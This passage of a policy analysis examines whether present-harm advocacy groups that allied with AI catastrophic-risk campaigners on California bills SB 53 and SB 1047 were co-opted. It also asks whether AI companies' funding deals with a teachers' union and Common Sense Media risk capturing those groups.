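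Groups that joined the alliance had already answered the charge that it distracted from present harms. Encode rejected the "false choice" between the two causes, and the voice actors' association NAVA endorsed a present-harm bill and a catastrophic-risk bill in one letter. The labor federation's record is probably the most persuasive reply, because the federation supported SB 53 and kept fighting for its own bill until it won, which a distracted union would have had trouble doing.

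That reply does not fully answer the worry about co-optation, that a partner starts to adjust its demands to the alliance's needs. The parents' and youth groups that endorsed SB 53 after its audit requirement was removed may have judged that a weaker law was better than another veto. But these groups usually press technology companies for more, and here they publicly accepted a weakened bill in which they had gained nothing for the children they represent.

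### When AI companies find their own partners

AI companies can also offer present-harm advocates something, and they have more money than catastrophic-risk groups. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI, with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had been preparing rival California ballot measures on children's use of AI, agreed to support a single measure instead.

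These arrangements raise the question of capture more directly than endorsing SB 1047 did. A union gets no training center for signing a letter with the Future of Life Institute. When a company helps write a child-safety proposal, it can shape rules that will apply to its own chatbot, and the advocacy group lends it credibility with parents. The group may get protections sooner than by fighting a company that can pay for a statewide campaign.

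The teachers' union and Common Sense Media both continued to speak out afterward, opposing the Great American AI Act in June 2026. But that draft threatened state laws both groups cared about, so opposing it fit easily with their usual work. A harder test would be a bill on classroom software or children's chatbots that their members wanted and their corporate partners did not.
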